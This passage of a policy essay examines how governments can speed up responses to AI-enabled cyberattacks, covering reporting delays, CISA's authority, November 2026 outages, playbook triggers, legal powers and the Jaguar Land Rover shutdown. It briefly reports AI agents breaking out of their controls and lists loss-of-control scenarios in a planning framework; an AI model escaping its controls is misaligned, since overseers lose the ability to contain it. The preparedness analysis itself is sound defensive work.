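How much these hours matter depends on how fast the attack spreads. If the number of victims doubles every T hours, a delay of D hours multiplies it by 2^(D/T). Assume that the attack has five victims at the moment of discovery and that the number doubles every six hours. Neither figure comes from a real attack. Twenty-four hours then contain four doublings:

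5 × 2^(24/6) = 5 × 16 = 80 victims

A warning after 12 hours would come when the attackers had compromised 20 customers. If that number kept growing at the same rate, they would reach all 400 of the supplier's customers after about 38 hours. In practice the spread would slow down as they ran short of new targets, but it could still be over before the 72-hour report was due.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the number of victims doubles every two days, taking 24 hours to check the facts does little harm, since five victims become about seven. The formula also doesn't fit an attack that reaches everyone at once. If the ConnectWise attackers made all their sign-in attempts on a single night, a faster warning, sent the next morning, would mainly have helped with recovery.

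Delay also builds up when the helpers run out. The number of response teams in use equals the number of new incidents per day times the days that each one takes. Assume that every incident occupies one team for 15 days:

4 incidents a day × 15 days = 60 teams

40 incidents a day × 15 days = 600 teams

If a country has exactly 60 teams, all busy, and incidents jump from four a day to 40, only four teams become free each day. The other 36 victims join a queue, which grows to 252 after a week. A tenfold jump is far more than response firms reported in November, but even a doubling would raise the need from 60 teams to 120. Shortening the work helps as much as hiring. If a team could stop the spread in five days and leave the rebuilding to others, 40 incidents a day would need 200 teams instead of 600.

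### CISA's authority and staff

CISA is the obvious agency to put the fragments together, but it cannot direct how other agencies respond. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an essay from the think tank CSIS, argues that CISA "lacks clear authoritative powers to direct other government entities" in a crisis. That is slightly too broad, because CISA can order civilian federal agencies to secure their own computers, as it did after the SolarWinds breach. But it cannot tell the FBI where to send agents or the Department of Energy which utility to help first.

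The essay proposes a stronger lead agency and a physical operations centre where CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy, the military, the intelligence agencies and state officials would work side by side, partly because a large attack may take down the networks they would otherwise use to confer. The centre would be the easier reform, since no agency has to give up power for it. It would save the time people spend finding one another, but disputes between agencies could last just as long in person.

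The Trump administration has also cut CISA's workforce by about a third, Cooper and colleagues wrote in March. The agency is now hiring again, with roughly 400 candidates in hiring or clearance procedures and at least 600 further hires planned (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). CISA had about 3,300 staff before the cuts, so a thousand recruits would nearly restore the numbers. But candidates can't help utilities while they wait for security clearances, and new staff need time to learn whom to call in each sector.

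In October President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA did not appear in the plan, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later the agency was still absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts told Geller (2026), for *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. CISA may be contributing privately, and a group of advisers may never have to run an emergency response. But having two federal bodies to deal with gives an operator one more thing to work out during an attack.

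In the middle of the November disruptions, Sean Cairncross left as national cyber director, the president's main adviser on cybersecurity. Jay Clayton, already director of national intelligence and head of the task force, took over temporarily, and the White House chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as its nominee for the permanent post. Mike LoSapio, the nominee to run CISA, faced opposition from senators of both parties. The White House said it was reorganising its operational and policy structure for cyber, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

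One person with three posts can settle some questions without a meeting, but can also become a bottleneck, particularly if a crisis needs an intelligence judgement and a policy decision in the same hour. A former senior cyber official complained to Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". An administration official replied that Clayton's jobs overlap and that the arrangement will last only until the Senate confirms Davies. Either way, a contact list that named individuals in October was out of date by December. The coordination structure may also change, since the administration reportedly plans to update Directive 41.

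### Are the events linked?

Several well-known services failed within a week in November 2026. Officials did not know from the start whether the failures had one cause, unlike the reader of the invented attack, who knows that its five break-ins do. The table combines the list of outages in ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) with Microsoft's explanation of its email outage, from KIRO 7's *Microsoft attributes massive global email outage to technical issue* (2026).

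| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft email in 74 countries, for about 24 hours | Network capacity upgrade |
| 13 November | All US flights, for several hours | Cable replacement at an aviation facility in Arkansas overloaded an older system |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase, with delays at several large banks | Software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines' apps for pilots | "Technology issue" |
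| 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for some users | Internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-in at Marriott hotels | Technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified internal network at the National Security Agency, which slowed down | Routine maintenance |

The stated causes are ordinary and mostly unrelated, which is consistent with officials' denials of an attack, and there is no good reason to think AI caused the outages. They may look like a pattern partly because outages were getting more attention. Only a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users reported trouble, which might not have made national news a month earlier. The bank delays were linked, though, because a fault at one bank held up transactions at others.

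The break-ins at federal agencies are harder to interpret. On 24 November the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed a breach of an unclassified system for open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). The Treasury's financial crimes bureau disclosed an intrusion that evening. Days earlier the FBI had said it was investigating a breach involving a database of fugitives. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) lists cyberattacks this year that caused outages or data breaches at the departments of Defense, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, and another on the federal bankruptcy courts.

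*US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the hackers in the CIA case may have used ARTEX and that investigators suspected China but had not confirmed it. The next day, officials were citing no wider attack, according to *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026). By 4 December, officials were saying that China-linked hackers had used ARTEX against the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, though some of the intrusions were still unconfirmed, according to *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (YAC News, 2026). YAC News is a small outlet, and its report needs corroboration. If it is right, officials took at least ten days to publicly connect three incidents, and they still have not linked the Treasury intrusion to them.

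Timing is weak evidence that breaches are linked, because agencies announce a breach after they find it, which may be long after the attackers got in. So is a shared tool, if anyone can obtain a copy. Investigators learn more from a shared control server, the same stolen password or a supplier that all the victims use. To find these, they must compare logs from several organisations, each of which may have its own lawyers, secrecy rules and log formats. They will have to do this again if Jay Clayton, the acting US cyber director, is right that "we're going to see more" outages (Stanciuc, 2026, *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*).

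### Which delays are worth keeping?

The timetable in the invented case is pessimistic in some ways. A utility that wants help has good reason to call before the legal deadline. Engineers at different companies often message one another well before anyone files an official report, so a government that counted only those reports would underestimate how fast news travels.

But informal sharing depends on knowing people. A large bank has a security team with friends across the industry, while a small water utility may have one IT contractor. Some industry centres that spread warnings have lost funding and now charge membership fees, according to CSIS. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing incidents. Reuters reported that OpenAI and other AI firms were often weeks or months late in disclosing a series of cases in which AI agents broke out of their controls, and sometimes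 disclosed them only after independent researchers had discovered them. Even someone willing to report a problem can get stuck, as the researcher who reported CISA's leaked credentials did in May.

Several delays improve nobody's decision, and governments could remove them:

- looking for the right person to call
- sending the same facts to several agencies on different forms
- holding back technical traces because a liability law has lapsed
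- waiting for a severity rating before the agencies first talk to one another
- waiting to learn who the attacker is before helping the victim

Other delays are worth accepting. An engineer who checks that a pump can run safely by hand before disconnecting its controls may prevent the outage the attackers wanted. A judge's review protects the owners of private computers when the FBI wants to alter files on them. The 2015 law requires companies to remove personal information unrelated to the threat before they share data, which also takes some time. Attribution may take the longest. A government can help a utility immediately and still need weeks to decide whom to blame. Cooper and colleagues warn that misidentifying an attacker, or the machines an attacker is using, could seriously harm innocent parties. Retaliation can also provoke a hostile state.

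Governments can shorten many of these useful checks without dropping them, for instance by having a judge and a control engineer on call at night. The severity rating is harder to speed up, because early ratings will often be wrong and waiting for a careful one will often take too long. The EU's two-stage reports can avoid this problem by requiring little more than a suspicion for the 24-hour warning and giving the victim until the 72-hour report to assess the damage.

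## Which decisions can be made before an attack?

Governments can settle in advance who acts, what that person may do without asking permission and how much evidence they need first. This works best for steps that cause little disruption and are easy to undo, such as closing a supplier's remote connection for a day. Whether to retaliate, or when a damaged plant is safe to restart, depends on facts that nobody has until the attack happens. For those decisions, planners can only choose who will make them and what information that person will need.

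### The parts of a playbook page

A trigger has to be something the person on duty can observe, such as "two utilities find the same unknown administrator account within 12 hours." "A serious attack on the water sector" fails as a trigger because somebody must first judge what counts as serious, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

CISA already uses this kind of trigger for patching, so deadlines start without anyone calling a meeting. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them put off the rest. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists the four tests: whether the machine is exposed, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage a successful attack would allow. An agency has three days to fix a flaw at the dangerous end of all four, according to the email company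 Paubox, and two weeks or two months to fix less dangerous ones.

The FBI's Countershift campaign urges organisations to settle who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services, according to *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026). A playbook should give that decision to a post rather than a named person, because people leave, and should include a deputy for when the first choice is unavailable.

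A pre-authorised action is a step that this person may take at once when the trigger occurs. The most useful one is often isolation, which means cutting a system off from outside networks while it keeps providing its essential service. Staff can do that safely only if they already know which connections the plant can run without. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, describes the alternative, in which someone at a small water utility gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without stopping the water. The page should also protect staff who follow it in good faith, because a supervisor who expects punishment for a false alarm will phone the boss first, even when authorised to act at once.

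Two time limits matter, one on how long the decision-maker has before the deputy takes over and one on how long the action lasts before somebody must decide again. US law sets a limit of the second kind on emergency orders to electricity grid operators, which expire after 15 days unless the government renews them. Afterwards, people who took no part in the decision should review it and judge it by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

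Besides contact details, companies need to know in advance what will happen after they call, because not knowing makes them hesitate. In guidance that CISA distributes, the FBI says it often asks only for log files and copies of affected machines, and looks for ways to investigate without taking computers out of service.

The people on the list also need a way to communicate that still works during the attack. A playbook that relied on Microsoft's email would have been useless during November's outage, and even when email works, an intruder may be reading it. Printed copies, phones on two different networks and an agreed meeting place are inexpensive precautions. Customers also need to hear from the operator. In September, *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CISA, the FBI and foreign agencies had issued advice for service providers on communicating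 during outages.

### A specimen page

The page below is for the invented attack on the maintenance company that serves 400 small utilities. The entries are illustrative and do not come from any government's plan.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An intruder enters utilities' control systems through a maintenance company's remote access |
| Trigger | Two utilities report the same unknown administrator account within 12 hours, or the company confirms an intruder in its remote-access system |
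| Who decides | Maintenance company: duty operations manager (deputy: head of security). Each utility: shift supervisor (deputy: plant manager). CISA: senior watch officer (deputy: next on the rota) |
| Actions allowed at once | The company closes remote sessions to all 400 customers. Each utility unplugs the link at its own end and runs on local controls. CISA sends every customer the technical traces |
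| Limits | Do not wipe or restart control computers. Do not unplug the link if nobody on site can run the plant without it |
| Time | After 30 minutes without a decision, the deputy decides. After 24 hours, the plant manager decides afresh whether to stay disconnected; the link never reopens by itself |
| Contacts | CISA's operations centre, the local FBI office, the state emergency office and the company's security desk, with two numbers for each |
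| Communications | A conference line outside the company's network; a printed phone list; radio if the phones fail |
| Review | Within 30 days, by an engineer and a lawyer from outside the organisations involved |

Everyone assigned an action on the page already has the legal power to take it. The maintenance company controls its own servers, each utility controls its own wiring, and CISA needs only permission to share what the victims found. The company and its customers can write that permission into their contracts, so nobody has to consult lawyers on the day of an attack.

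In the earlier example, the attackers had reached five utilities when an engineer discovered the attack at 2 p.m., and the number was doubling every six hours. Suppose a second utility reports the same account at 4 p.m. and the company closes all its connections at 5 p.m. Three hours is half a doubling time:

5 × 2^(3/6) ≈ 7 victims

After 24 hours without a response, there would have been 80. But the page does nothing about the hours before 2 p.m., and closing the link will not remove an intruder who has already set up another way in. The seven utilities will still need expert help.

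### How sure must an official be?

At 4 p.m. nobody can be certain that the two reports describe an attack. The usual rule for acting on uncertain evidence is to compare the expected benefit with the cost:

act if p × L > C, or equivalently if p > C / L

Here p is the probability that the attack is real, L is the loss that acting would prevent if the attack is real, and C is the cost of acting. If disconnecting a system costs $100 million and would prevent $2 billion in losses, the threshold for p is 100 / 2,000, or 5%. If it would prevent only $1 billion in losses, the threshold is 10%.

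L, the damage a step would avert, is often much smaller than the attack's total damage. Disconnecting a company whose files the attackers have already encrypted averts very little, however bad the attack is. L also shrinks with each hour an attack spreads, so an official who waits needs stronger evidence to justify the same step.

An official who disconnected every time the probability of an attack was exactly 5% would break even. Twenty disconnections would cost $2 billion, and the one made in response to a real attack would save $2 billion. The threshold still feels uncomfortably low because the other 19 would be responses to false alarms. At a probability of 20%, four out of five alarms would still be false, but 20 disconnections would save $8 billion for the same cost.

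The simple rule compares acting now with never acting. Often there is a third choice, which is to check first. Suppose a few hours of checking would settle the matter, but half of the avoidable loss would occur in the meantime. The expected gains are then:

Act now: p × $2 billion − $100 million

Check first: p × ($1 billion − $100 million)

Checking first and disconnecting immediately are equally good when p is about 9%. Between 5% and 9%, it is better to check first, although the simple rule would favour disconnecting. Above 9%, the official should disconnect without waiting for a check. A faster check raises the 9% threshold.

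Companies and the public also have different thresholds. If a company would bear only $400 million of the $2 billion loss but the whole cost of disconnecting, its threshold is 25%. At a probability of 15%, it could reasonably keep running even though everyone who depends on it would prefer that it stopped. Governments can narrow the gap by sharing the cost of disconnecting or requiring companies to do it.

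The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows p. Two experts can read the same logs and estimate 3% and 15%, and serious attacks are too rare for anyone to have a good track record. The rule is therefore more useful in planning than during an attack. Planners can calculate the threshold in advance, identify which observations would put the probability well above it, and make those observations the trigger. When the estimate is close to the threshold, the page should leave the decision to a person. Some losses are also hard to express in dollars, so if a disconnection could leave a hospital without water, the page should include a firm limit as well as a calculation.

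### Four kinds of action and their legal basis

The cost of acting depends heavily on whose computers the action touches. The table compares four steps under US law.

| Action | Legal basis | Main risk | What officials can settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a system | The owner's control of its own property; a government order needs a specific law | It stops the service that it was meant to protect | Nearly everything, including permission to act at once |
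| Emergency patching order | CISA's power over federal civilian agencies; some regulators' powers over companies | A faulty patch breaks many machines together | Triggers, deadlines and exceptions |
| Removing malware from private devices | A warrant from a judge | Damage to a device whose owner did nothing wrong | Draft applications, technical tests and a judge on call |
| Operations against attackers' servers | A warrant for servers in the United States; presidential and military authority abroad | Harm to a third party, or retaliation | Who decides, and what is off limits |

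Orders to patch quickly carry a risk because updates can be faulty. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Customers had let the update install itself quickly because it protected them against new attacks. CISA's June directive makes some allowance for this risk by letting agencies that would have severe difficulty installing a patch ask CISA how to handle it. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them as a reason for the order. CISA also encouraged everyone else to adopt similar rules, but it cannot compel them to. Even three days is much longer than the quickest intrusions take.

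Removing malware from other people's devices became easier in December 2016, when a change to the federal rules of criminal procedure let one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in many districts at once. By January 2025 the FBI had used warrants to remove PlugX, a spying program that it attributed to Chinese hackers, from more than 4,000 American computers. A judge cannot sign such a warrant before anyone knows what the malware is or where it runs, but the FBI can prepare the paperwork in advance and test its removal command on its own machines. Deleting malware doesn't fix the vulnerability that let it in, so attackers can return if the owner does nothing.

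Operations against the servers attackers use are the hardest to authorise beforehand. Congress partly did so in 2018, when it allowed the president to order the military to disrupt attackers in foreign networks if Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" against the United States. Meeting that condition requires establishing who is responsible, which may take weeks. Attackers also commonly work through hacked machines that belong to others, so the target may be a server owned by a bystander such as a clinic.

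Japan has put more of the procedure in writing. In May 2025 its parliament passed an active cyber defence law that allows police and the armed forces to enter and disable servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad, before the situation amounts to an armed attack. The law also requires operators of essential infrastructure to report intrusions, and lets the government analyse technical data, such as network addresses, from internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders, but not the content of messages. An independent commission must approve operations in advance, but in urgent cases officials may act first and notify it afterwards. At the time, the government planned to phase in the system and have all of it working in 2027.

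The Japanese law settles in advance which service acts, against what, with whose approval, and what happens if there is no time to get approval. These decisions would otherwise take up the first day of a crisis. The law can't settle whether entering a server in another country without that country's consent violates international law, because states disagree and no parliament can resolve the matter alone. The exception for urgent cases will also need monitoring, because approval afterwards could become normal if AI-accelerated attacks make every case urgent.

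### What US agencies ask organisations to prepare

Countershift runs from 30 November 2026 to 1 March 2027 and involves all 55 FBI field offices, with expertise from CISA and the National Security Agency, according to Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*. The FBI offers it to organisations of every size, from the largest companies to family businesses and county governments. The campaign has six aims:

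- use AI to stop break-ins that move too fast for people
- protect the passwords and keys that programs use to sign in to one another
- look for malicious code in updates from trusted suppliers
- put security controls on AI systems
- check the identity of job applicants, staff and vendors before giving them access
- prepare workarounds so that services keep running during an attack

The last aim is closest to a playbook. Otto (2026) reported in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* that the campaign also covers outages that disable recovery systems. A plan can easily overlook these outages if it assumes that backups will work.

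If a company lets defensive software disconnect machines by itself, the person who configures the software makes the decision, perhaps months before an attack. This is usually sensible for office laptops, since a wrong disconnection interrupts one person's work for a morning. On a computer that controls a pump, the settings need as careful a review as any other pre-authorised action, and they should limit how much the software may switch off.

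Countershift is only advice, and it prepares individual organisations. It can help a utility decide who may unplug a cable, but it doesn't determine which federal official calls the other 399. Thomas told Zurier that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, the fourth should hear about it in time to act.

CISA's internal plan covers that kind of decision, though only inside the agency. In a memo of 2 November, acting director Nick Andersen gave senior staff the agency's goals for the 2027 financial year and the information they need to meet them (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). The goals include understanding dangerous dependencies between sectors, disrupting major threats and fixing weaknesses that many systems share. The memo appears to be the same guidance whose military vocabulary DiMolfetta noted. In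 military planning, commanders list in advance the facts that staff must report immediately because a decision depends on them. Such a list would become a set of triggers if it also specified the action that follows from each fact.

The most complete template is an older how-to guide to contingency plans, which CISA requested from a federally funded research centre run by RAND, a policy research institute. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) summarises it for managers. The guide is for organisations that provide "national critical functions", such as supplying water or generating electricity. A plan in this format sets out each organisation's role, what the organisations must tell one another, how they will coordinate, which failures could spread to other services and what to fix beforehand.

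A lead organisation first assembles a team from the bodies that would have to respond. The team gathers data on the threats, writes down its objectives, works out possible courses of action, drafts the plan and then looks for what could make the plan fail. That last step is easy to skip, but for the specimen page it would lead the team to consider that the intruder may have read the page, or that all 400 utilities may depend on the same few engineers to run their plants by hand. Kotila and colleagues consider the planning itself as important as the document, because people learn what the others can do. They also tell organisations to test the plan, train with it and keep it up to date.

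### Choosing what to prepare for

Governments cannot write a plan for every possible attack, so they usually rank threats by likelihood and damage and prepare for those that rank highest. This ranking is difficult when experts disagree widely about what AI will be able to do and when. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead identifying the abilities a government would need across many crises, an approach defence planners have used for decades.

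One approach begins with a library of 28 scenarios in four classes: AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-enabled biological threats, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. Three yes-or-no features are chosen for each class, and a scenario is sought for each of the eight combinations, so that the library isn't limited to scenarios that come easily to mind. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. An older American set was less varied: 12 of its 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities that planners drew from it.

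Each ability pairs a function with a target. For instance, "contain × deployment" means containing AI systems already in use. For every scenario, a rater answers yes or no to whether the ability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the ability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity score, from 1 (a national crisis) to 3 (a threat to human existence).

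A government then picks a decision rule. The ability's priority is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Rule | The ability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it applies, with effectiveness of at least 2 and side effects of at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | its effectiveness is 3 and its side effects are at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are 1 |
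| Load-bearing | the response fails without it and its effectiveness is at least 2 |
| Worst-case | it passes the load-bearing rule and the scenario's severity is 3 |

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions passed in just 4% of scenarios. Containing deployed AI systems passed it in 32%, the highest share. This makes sense, since a good contact list helps in nearly any crisis but seldom ends one. The raters also judged that governments could improvise some of the response to cyberattacks with existing institutions. Loss of control looked much worse, with some scenarios requiring 12 of the 13 rated abilities at once.

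These ratings rest on too little evidence to guide a budget. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, each at most twice, and the raters were members of the research team rather than outside experts. Mengesha and colleagues describe the results as illustrative. The ratings also assume a generic competent government, so they don't show whether CISA, with its reduced staff, could do what a scenario requires. CISA's October strategy includes a review of whether its existing capabilities are sufficient, according to Starks (2026) in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*.

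The method also sets no triggers, a limitation Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. It can help a government decide which staff, powers and agreements to have ready, but someone still has to write the plan for using them. Their most practical advice, which doesn't depend on the ratings, is to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis now and find out whether the companies and foreign agencies that would have to help are in contact with one another.

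### Objections to deciding in advance

Real events differ from the ones planned for, and a detailed plan can do harm if officials follow it after the facts have changed. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

Playbooks work better when their triggers describe effects instead of causes. A page for "card payments have failed in three states for two hours" works for ransomware, a software bug or a cut cable. Andersen made a related point after November's outages when he urged organisations to prepare for technical failures of every kind (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). A page should also let the decision-maker depart from it and record the reason.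 Even when the scenario doesn't match the event, the phone numbers and legal permissions usually remain useful.

False alarms are a more serious problem, because the threshold rule allows so many of them. Each one costs money, and staff who have repeatedly disconnected a plant for nothing will hesitate the next time. If two reports are enough to disconnect 400 utilities, an attacker could also fake two reports to trigger the disconnection.

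These drawbacks are tolerable for steps that cause little disruption. A utility that can run on local controls loses little when its maintenance company is cut off for an afternoon, so an attacker gains little by tricking it. A call back to a known number will also catch most fake reports, and reviewers can count the false alarms and tighten a trigger that produces too many. The objection is largely right for highly disruptive steps. Shutting down a pipeline or a payment system on the basis of two phone calls would be reckless, and a playbook should reserve those decisions for a senior official with a short deadline and a prepared list of questions.

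Governments may also abuse emergency powers or fail to give them up. In April 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks so that the Treasury could impose sanctions on hackers, and presidents of both parties renewed it for at least ten years. An expiry date offers little protection if the official who holds the power can extend it alone. Requiring approval from a judge or an independent commission is a stronger safeguard. So is a short, public list of permitted actions, because a court can tell when an official has gone beyond it.

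Writing powers down in advance can make them easier to use, including for the wrong purpose. But a government that hasn't done so will probably improvise in a crisis, when lawmakers have little time to debate limits. Some powers are also more dangerous than others. A water utility disconnecting its own network gives nobody much power over citizens, but the authority to enter private computers or inspect internet traffic needs much stricter limits.

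## What should governments do when attacks stop factories and chip production?

When an attack stops a factory, a government can help the owner restart it safely and get money to its suppliers before they run out of cash. The owner still runs the plant and makes most decisions. Lost chip production is harder to make up, because few other plants can make the same chip and each batch takes months. A government can order chip makers to serve hospitals or the armed forces first, but this shifts the shortage to other customers without adding to the supply.

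### The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown

Hackers broke into the computers of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by India's Tata group, in late August 2025. JLR announced on 2 September that it had shut down its systems to limit the damage (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025), and its factories around the world stopped. On 23 September JLR extended the pause to 1 October. Limited production resumed on 8 October, about five weeks after the stop, and output returned to normal only in mid-November (JLR, 2026).

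When a cyberattack shut down Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the company told thousands of factory workers to stay at home (The Star, *Inside the US$2.5bil cyberattack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover*, 2026). The most careful estimate of the loss to the UK is £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion), with more than 5,000 organisations affected. It comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents by their economic cost. JLR's British plants made nearly 5,000 fewer vehicles a week, which cost the company £108 million a week in fixed costs and lost profit. Nearly 1,000 direct suppliers lost work, as did thousands of smaller firms further down the supply chain. Some cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one supplier took out a personally backed loan to keep going.

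The £1.9 billion is the output of a model, and one of its assumptions turned out to be too gloomy. The Centre assumed that production would climb in a straight line from 8 October to full output in early January, about 13 weeks later. JLR got there in about five and a half. A plant that recovers in a straight line loses half its normal output along the way, so the faster recovery saved JLR roughly:

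(13 − 5.5) / 2 × £108 million ≈ £400 million

Suppliers would also have lost less, because the Centre used the same production schedule to estimate their losses. The true total may therefore be £1.5 billion or lower, which would still make the attack one of the most expensive cyberattacks in British history.

Most of the damage came from lost production. JLR's own costs for dealing with the attack were much smaller, at £196 million for July to September (JLR, 2025) and another £64 million for the following quarter (JLR, 2026).

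Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose cybercriminal group, initially claimed responsibility for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (The Star, 2026) reports that by June 2026 investigators suspected Russian hackers instead. Whether the Russian state ordered the attack is unproven. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a former FBI official who suspects that the Kremlin at least tacitly approved, partly because there was apparently no ransom demand. Ashish Shrestha, JLR's security chief at the time, wouldn't confirm who was responsible, but recalled that the attackers told him within the first 24 hours not to involve law enforcement, which ordinary criminals also tend to want. A support scheme that depended on knowing whether the attacker was a criminal or a state would have started nine months late, if at all.

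### The unused loan guarantee

In late September 2025 the British government promised to guarantee part of a £1.5 billion commercial loan to JLR, to be repaid over five years. UK Export Finance, the state agency that supports exporters, provided the guarantee, and HSBC, NatWest and the Japanese bank MUFG agreed to lend the money.

UK Export Finance's chief executive, Tim Reid, told the business secretary, Peter Kyle, that the Jaguar Land Rover loan guarantee exceeded the agency's risk limits and so needed explicit government approval, as GTR's *Jaguar Land Rover cover went beyond UK Export Finance risk limits* explains. Kyle formally instructed the agency to go ahead. Their letters are dated 25 and 26 September, according to Mahajan (2025), in *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*. Ministers can evidently override such limits quickly once they have decided to,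 but by the time they did so here, the factories had been idle for almost four weeks.

JLR had not drawn on the loan by the end of December 2025 and still had not by 30 June 2026, according to JLR (2026), so none of the guaranteed money had reached a supplier by then.

The government considered helping suppliers directly, by paying idle workers' wages or lending to the suppliers, Autocar reported. Ministers preferred the guarantee because JLR already knew its suppliers and could pass money on as needed, according to a statement reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Jaguar Land Rover* (2025). The chair of Parliament's Business and Trade Committee was not satisfied, and asked in a letter whether JLR had drawn any of the loan and why the government had not supported the smaller suppliers directly, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2025).

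A guarantee can work without anyone drawing on the loan. Banks and suppliers may keep dealing with a company if they know it can borrow another £1.5 billion. JEC's *JLR Reports Q2 FY26 Results* lists a £500 million scheme to finance suppliers among JLR's measures, and the company may have felt freer to set it up with the loan in reserve. There is little evidence that the guarantee worked this way, though. JLR had signed a £2 billion loan facility with private lenders on 22 September, days before the government offered its guarantee, so it probably wasn't about to run out of money. Its small suppliers had the more urgent problem. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that small businesses were getting help through JLR's scheme but that "more work needs to be done".

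Job numbers are also a poor test of whether the guarantee worked. The government said it would protect 34,000 jobs at JLR and 120,000 at suppliers. In September 2026 JLR opened a voluntary redundancy programme, and The News International's *Jaguar Land Rover confirms job cuts* (2026) cites a report that up to 4,000 people could leave because of tariffs and falling sales. Neither those cuts nor the jobs that survived prove whether the guarantee worked.

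The JLR case shows that help for a stopped factory has to reach its suppliers early. A supplier with £600,000 in the bank and weekly costs of £150,000 for wages, rent and loan payments would run out of money in four weeks if its only customer stopped ordering and paying. JLR's production stopped for five weeks, and the recovery took nearly six more.

### Bringing a stopped plant back

Staff first have to isolate the plant from the office network, suppliers and other sites. Cutting all power at once would be a mistake, because a furnace that cools too quickly can crack and a paint shop needs its ventilation. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, workers kept the smelters going by switching to manual operation, while plants that depended more on computers slowed or stopped.

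Isolation works much better if the plant can run on its own for a while. A car factory constantly takes instructions from office systems about which model to build next and which parts to bring to the line. If the factory keeps a local copy of a few days' orders and parts lists, it can keep building cars while specialists deal with the office network. Governments could ask large manufacturers to test this once a year, during a planned stop.

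LG Energy Solution, a South Korean company that makes batteries for electric cars, fared better than JLR. It detected an attack early on Sunday 6 December 2026 and shut down its networks at home and abroad. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production* that by Monday seven of its 15 plants had passed security checks and resumed production. The other eight had no restart date. LG said that the malware had never been activated, so luck may have helped as well as the quick response. Some attacks on manufacturers stop production only briefly or not at all. Jones (2026) reported in *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim* that Foxconn, which assembles electronics for other companies, expected no material effect from an attack it confirmed in December.

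Once the plant is isolated, engineers check the safety systems, the separate controllers that stop a machine before it injures someone. In 2017 hackers planted malware called Triton in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An engineer should compare the program in each safety controller with a copy kept offline, then trip the system on purpose to see whether it works.

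Production settings need the same comparison. A robot that tightens a wheel bolt with too little force will not set off an alarm, and the cars may leave the factory before anyone notices. Staff therefore build a small batch and measure it before returning to normal speed. Outside control engineers are most useful at this stage, but governments have few to offer.

JLR restarted in an order that other manufacturers could copy. By 25 September it had restored much of its capacity to process invoices, so it could start paying suppliers what it owed them, and its parts centre was returning to full operation so that dealers could repair cars. Production resumed later, with engine and battery work among the first to restart because the assembly lines need those parts. Paying suppliers first makes sense even if the only goal is to build cars, since a line cannot restart if the company that makes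 its seats has closed.

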